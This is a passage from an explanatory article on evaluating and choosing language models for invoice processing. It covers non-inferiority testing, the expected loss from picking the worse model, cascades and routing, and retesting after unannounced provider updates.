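The firm can still choose, and it buys A, because even the top of the interval is below 5.3 points. Including the cost of mistakes, A costs 15.5 cents per invoice and B costs 20.5 cents, so A saves $50 a month on 1,000 invoices. The interval for that saving runs from $11 to $89.

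The choice depends on the cost of a mistake. At the measured gap, the two models would cost the same if a wrong record cost $4. The earlier estimate of that cost, which allowed for occasional overpayments, was $2.50. At $2.50, the gap B needs to break even falls to 3.2 points. A is still the better choice, but less clearly, because 3.2 lies inside the interval around the measured gap.

### Is the cheaper model good enough?

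A firm that already uses B and is considering A to save money might want stronger evidence than a lower expected cost. It can use a *non-inferiority test* to check whether the cheaper model is worse by more than an accepted margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the test for comparing a reference model with a candidate that has some other advantage, such as a lower price.

The test starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the data have to disprove it. If *ĝ* is the measured gap in favour of the reference model and *Δ* is the margin, the candidate passes at the 5% level if

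$$\hat g+1.645\,SE<\Delta$$

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only an error in one direction matters. For the firm, the left side is 4.2 points, so A passes with a margin of 5.3 points but would fail with a margin of 3. On the first 40 invoices, the left side was 13.1 points, which is too high to support a conclusion.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part, and the firm has to do it before seeing the results. Someone who already knows that the left side is 4.2 can declare success by setting the margin at 4.5. The firm's margin is hard to manipulate because it comes from the firm's own prices and costs. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests compressed versions of coding models on 542 tasks and uses a margin of 3 points, which is less than the smallest gain from moving up to a larger model (5.2 points). After correction for multiple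 tests, the p-values for models of three sizes were 0.051, below 0.001 and 0.051, so two of the three just missed the usual threshold of 0.05, even with more than 500 tasks.

If *d* is the share of discordant tasks and *δ* is the true gap, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{(\Delta-\delta)^2}$$

tasks. With 7% discordant invoices and a margin of 5.3 points, the firm would need about 150 invoices if the models were equally good, 390 if A were 2 points worse and 2,400 if it were 4 points worse.

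Developers of compressed models often skip this calculation. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that they frequently claim "negligible degradation" because two benchmark scores differ by a fraction of a point, and that such a claim needs a stated margin, a test and enough tasks.

Small losses can also add up over repeated switches. If the firm switches every year for five years, each time to a model that is 2 points worse, each switch may pass its test while the pass rate falls by 10 points. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this *biocreep*. The firm can prevent it by also setting a fixed minimum pass rate.

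### Does a wrong choice between similar models matter?

The strongest objection to all this testing is that choosing the worse of two similar models costs little. Suppose the true pass rates are 90% and 92%, and the firm picks the higher scorer on 40 invoices, tossing a coin if they tie. If the models' failures are unrelated, it picks the worse model about 38% of the time. Each wrong choice lowers the pass rate by 2 points, so the expected loss is 0.38 × 2, or about 0.75 points. This means seven or eight extra corrections in every 1,000 invoices, which cost about $11 a month.

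A larger true gap would make a wrong choice worse but also less likely. For two models, the expected loss is largest, at about 0.17 standard errors, when the true gap is about three-quarters of a standard error. In this example, that maximum is about 1.1 points.

The same reasoning shows how much a larger test is worth. After the first 40 invoices, A appeared to be $5 a month cheaper than B, with a standard error of $74. If *m* is the apparent saving and *s* its standard error, the expected loss from simply choosing A is

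$$s\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)-\frac{m}{s}\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)\right)\right]$$

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and *Φ* is the share of the curve to the left of a given point. The result is about $27 a month. (It treats the normal curve around the measured saving as the firm's belief about the true one, which probably overstates the loss, since good models seldom differ by 15 points.) After the 400 invoices, the expected loss falls to about 4 cents a month.

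The test therefore saved the firm up to $27 a month in expected losses. The runs cost $48. If the clerks had checked only the invoices on which the two records differed, their time would have cost at most $69, and the test would have paid for itself within five months. Checking all 400 invoices cost $600, which takes two years to recover. Further testing just to settle which of the two models is more accurate would be pointless for the firm.

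The objection holds for a small firm choosing between two good models whose mistakes cost $1.50 each. But a firm with a million invoices a month would lose about $11,000 a month instead of $11, so it should test more.

Pass rates can also hide rare, expensive failures. Suppose A turns one invoice in 500 into a $1,000 overpayment and B never does. A would then cost the firm $2,000 a month, but a test of 400 invoices would have a 45% chance of containing no such error. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a more extreme hypothetical example, in which a cheap model meets a 99% accuracy target but gets every question about a certain medication interaction wrong. Finding such failures through more testing is slow. The firm would be safer if a clerk approved every payment above a certain amount, whichever model it uses.

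The expected loss also grows with the number of candidates. If one model has a true rate of 92% and nine have 90%, a test on 40 invoices will lead to choosing one of the nine about 82% of the time, so the expected loss is about 1.6 percentage points. The loss can be larger if some of the ten are much weaker.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the test's only errors are random. If the firm tuned A's prompt more carefully than B's, and this gave A a 5-point advantage, A would usually win even if B were really 4 points better. A larger test would make this mistake more likely.

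### Using two models

The firm can use more than one model for its invoices. In a *cascade*, a cheap model handles every task, and a more expensive model repeats the task only if the first result fails a check. In *routing*, a program chooses a model for each task before either has run.

For invoices, a program could check that the line items add up to the total and that the supplier is in the database. Passing a flagged record to B costs 10 cents, and each mistake B corrects saves $1.50. Escalation pays for itself if the number of records B corrects, minus the number of correct records it spoils, is at least 6.7% (0.10/1.50) of those flagged.

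Random escalation fails this test, because B's net gain over A on the 400 invoices was only 2%. If the check instead flags 60% of A's wrong records and 5% of its correct ones, it sends about 10% of the invoices to B.

| Arrangement | Wrong records | Cost of 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 9.0% | $155 |
| B alone | 7.0% | $205 |
| A, with a random 10% sent to B | 8.8% | $162 |
| A, with flagged records sent to B | 6.4% | $126 |

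The cascade makes slightly fewer mistakes than B and costs less than A. But this assumes that B corrects half of the mistakes the check catches, as it did for A's failures overall. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that cascades using confidence scores often send later models queries that those models also get wrong. If the check mostly caught invoices that neither model could read, the saving over A alone could fall from $29 a month to less than $2.

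Published results on cascades and routing are mixed. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) cites earlier claims that the cascade FrugalGPT cut costs by up to 98% and another, AutoMix, by more than 50%. It adds that the savings shrink when the small model often fails, because the customer then pays for both models. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade of two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,319 school mathematics questions. It was about as accurate as the expensive model alone and cost less than half as much. A trained router, however, did no better than sending a random share of the questions to the expensive model.

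The tenfold saving in the title of that paper comes from a worked example. If the expensive model costs *ρ* times as much as the cheap one and handles a share *φ* of the requests, costs fall by a factor of

$$\frac{\rho}{\varphi\rho+(1-\varphi)}$$

With *ρ* = 25 and *φ* = 2%, the factor is about 17. But hard requests are often long, and if those sent to the expensive model use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the factor is only about 1.5. The router also has to identify which requests the cheap model will fail. If the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%, a router that can't distinguish easy requests from hard ones has to send 89% of them to the expensive model to average 98%, which saves little.

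*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison here, tested six routing methods with leading models on ten datasets. The best methods were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. These figures use the setting that turned out best for each method, so a buyer should expect somewhat smaller gains. Several methods did no better than GPT-5 alone, and FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

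*LLMRouter* (2026) is more favourable to routing. It found that always calling the largest model cost the most and did worse than using trained routers, because smaller models solved many of the queries that the largest one failed. No router was best at every balance of cost and quality.

Much of the gain from routing may come from recognising broad subjects. In a separate test with 20 small models, Li and colleagues found that the leading routers did about as well as picking the best model for each dataset. A company that handles both mathematics and programming can benefit from this kind of routing, but the firm processes only invoices. If one model reads handwriting better, the firm can use a simple rule to send handwritten invoices to that model.

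Checking answers with a language model is riskier than checking them with a program that adds up line items. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju had OpenAI models check the mathematics of smaller Qwen models. On school mathematics, a cheap checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from a much larger one, whose mistakes were harder to spot. On harder problems, a stronger checker accepted only about 5% of wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which would send nearly half the work to the expensive model. The models were small and fairly old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

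Rajput and colleagues also retrained the small model on the answers that the checker rejected. The model got worse, and the share of wrong answers that reached users rose as high as 32%, while the checker's figures stayed near 3%. The firm should therefore judge a cascade by records that clerks have checked, not by how many pass the automatic check.

The firm can evaluate this cascade without new runs, since it already has both models' records for all 400 invoices. It only needs to apply the check to A's records and replace the flagged ones with B's. It should make any changes to the check on the tuning set. A cascade also means two suppliers, two prompts and more software to maintain, which could easily cost a small firm more than $29 a month.

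### When to test again

If a price changes, the firm may only need to redo the calculation. At the measured gap of 2 points, B's extra accuracy is worth 3 cents per invoice, so B becomes the better buy if its price falls below 5 cents. If the mix of invoices changes, the firm can reweight its results by type, but it needs new test invoices if a new type appears, such as invoices in another language.

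Between tests, the clerks' corrections can reveal a problem. If they usually correct 90 of every 1,000 records, chance alone will rarely raise that number above 110 in a month. A higher count is a good reason to run the test again.

A new version of a model always needs a new test, but providers don't always announce changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that they can change a model's weights, safety rules or servers without changing the address customers send requests to. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that such changes make a published evaluation a less reliable guide to the system customers use.

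Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes at 189 *endpoints*, each one model offered by one provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers flagged only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 involved models with public weights, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

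No provider confirmed any particular change, and the method can't show whether a model got better or worse. It costs about 14 cents a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter supply the probabilities it needs.

Anthropic has confirmed changes of this kind in its own models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, while the models kept the same names. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 got worse answers for 56.5 hours after a change to the software that runs the model. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problems as resolved on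 17 September. A buyer who ran a whole test while these problems lasted could have underrated the model, which is another reason to spread a test over several days.

The harness can change as well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, scores on one of them fell by 3%. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected, so a retest has to use the same harness as the real work.

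For each retest, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends both a fixed set of tasks and a fresh one. On the fixed set, the firm can compare the new version with the old invoice by invoice, and the fresh set shows whether the invoices themselves have changed. *RADE* also suggests measuring the share of requests on which the outcome changes:

$$D=\Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x)\neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

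where *g*(*x*) is the outcome for request *x*, which for the firm would be a pass or a failure. This can reveal changes that the pass rate hides. Across 1,707 comparisons of related models, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* found that the typical share of changed results was about five times the change in accuracy, because most gains and losses cancelled out.

But *D* is above zero even if nothing has changed, because results vary from run to run. If two runs of the old version disagree on 10% of invoices, a *D* of 10% for the new version is no cause for concern. The firm should measure that baseline when it first buys the model, because it may not be able to run the old version later.

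*Test Before You Deploy* proposes an automatic gate that blocks an update until it passes the customer's own tests. This works if the provider lets customers choose when to update. After an unannounced change, the firm can only detect the problem and switch to another model. B would be a sensible replacement, since the firm has already tested it on the same 400 invoices.
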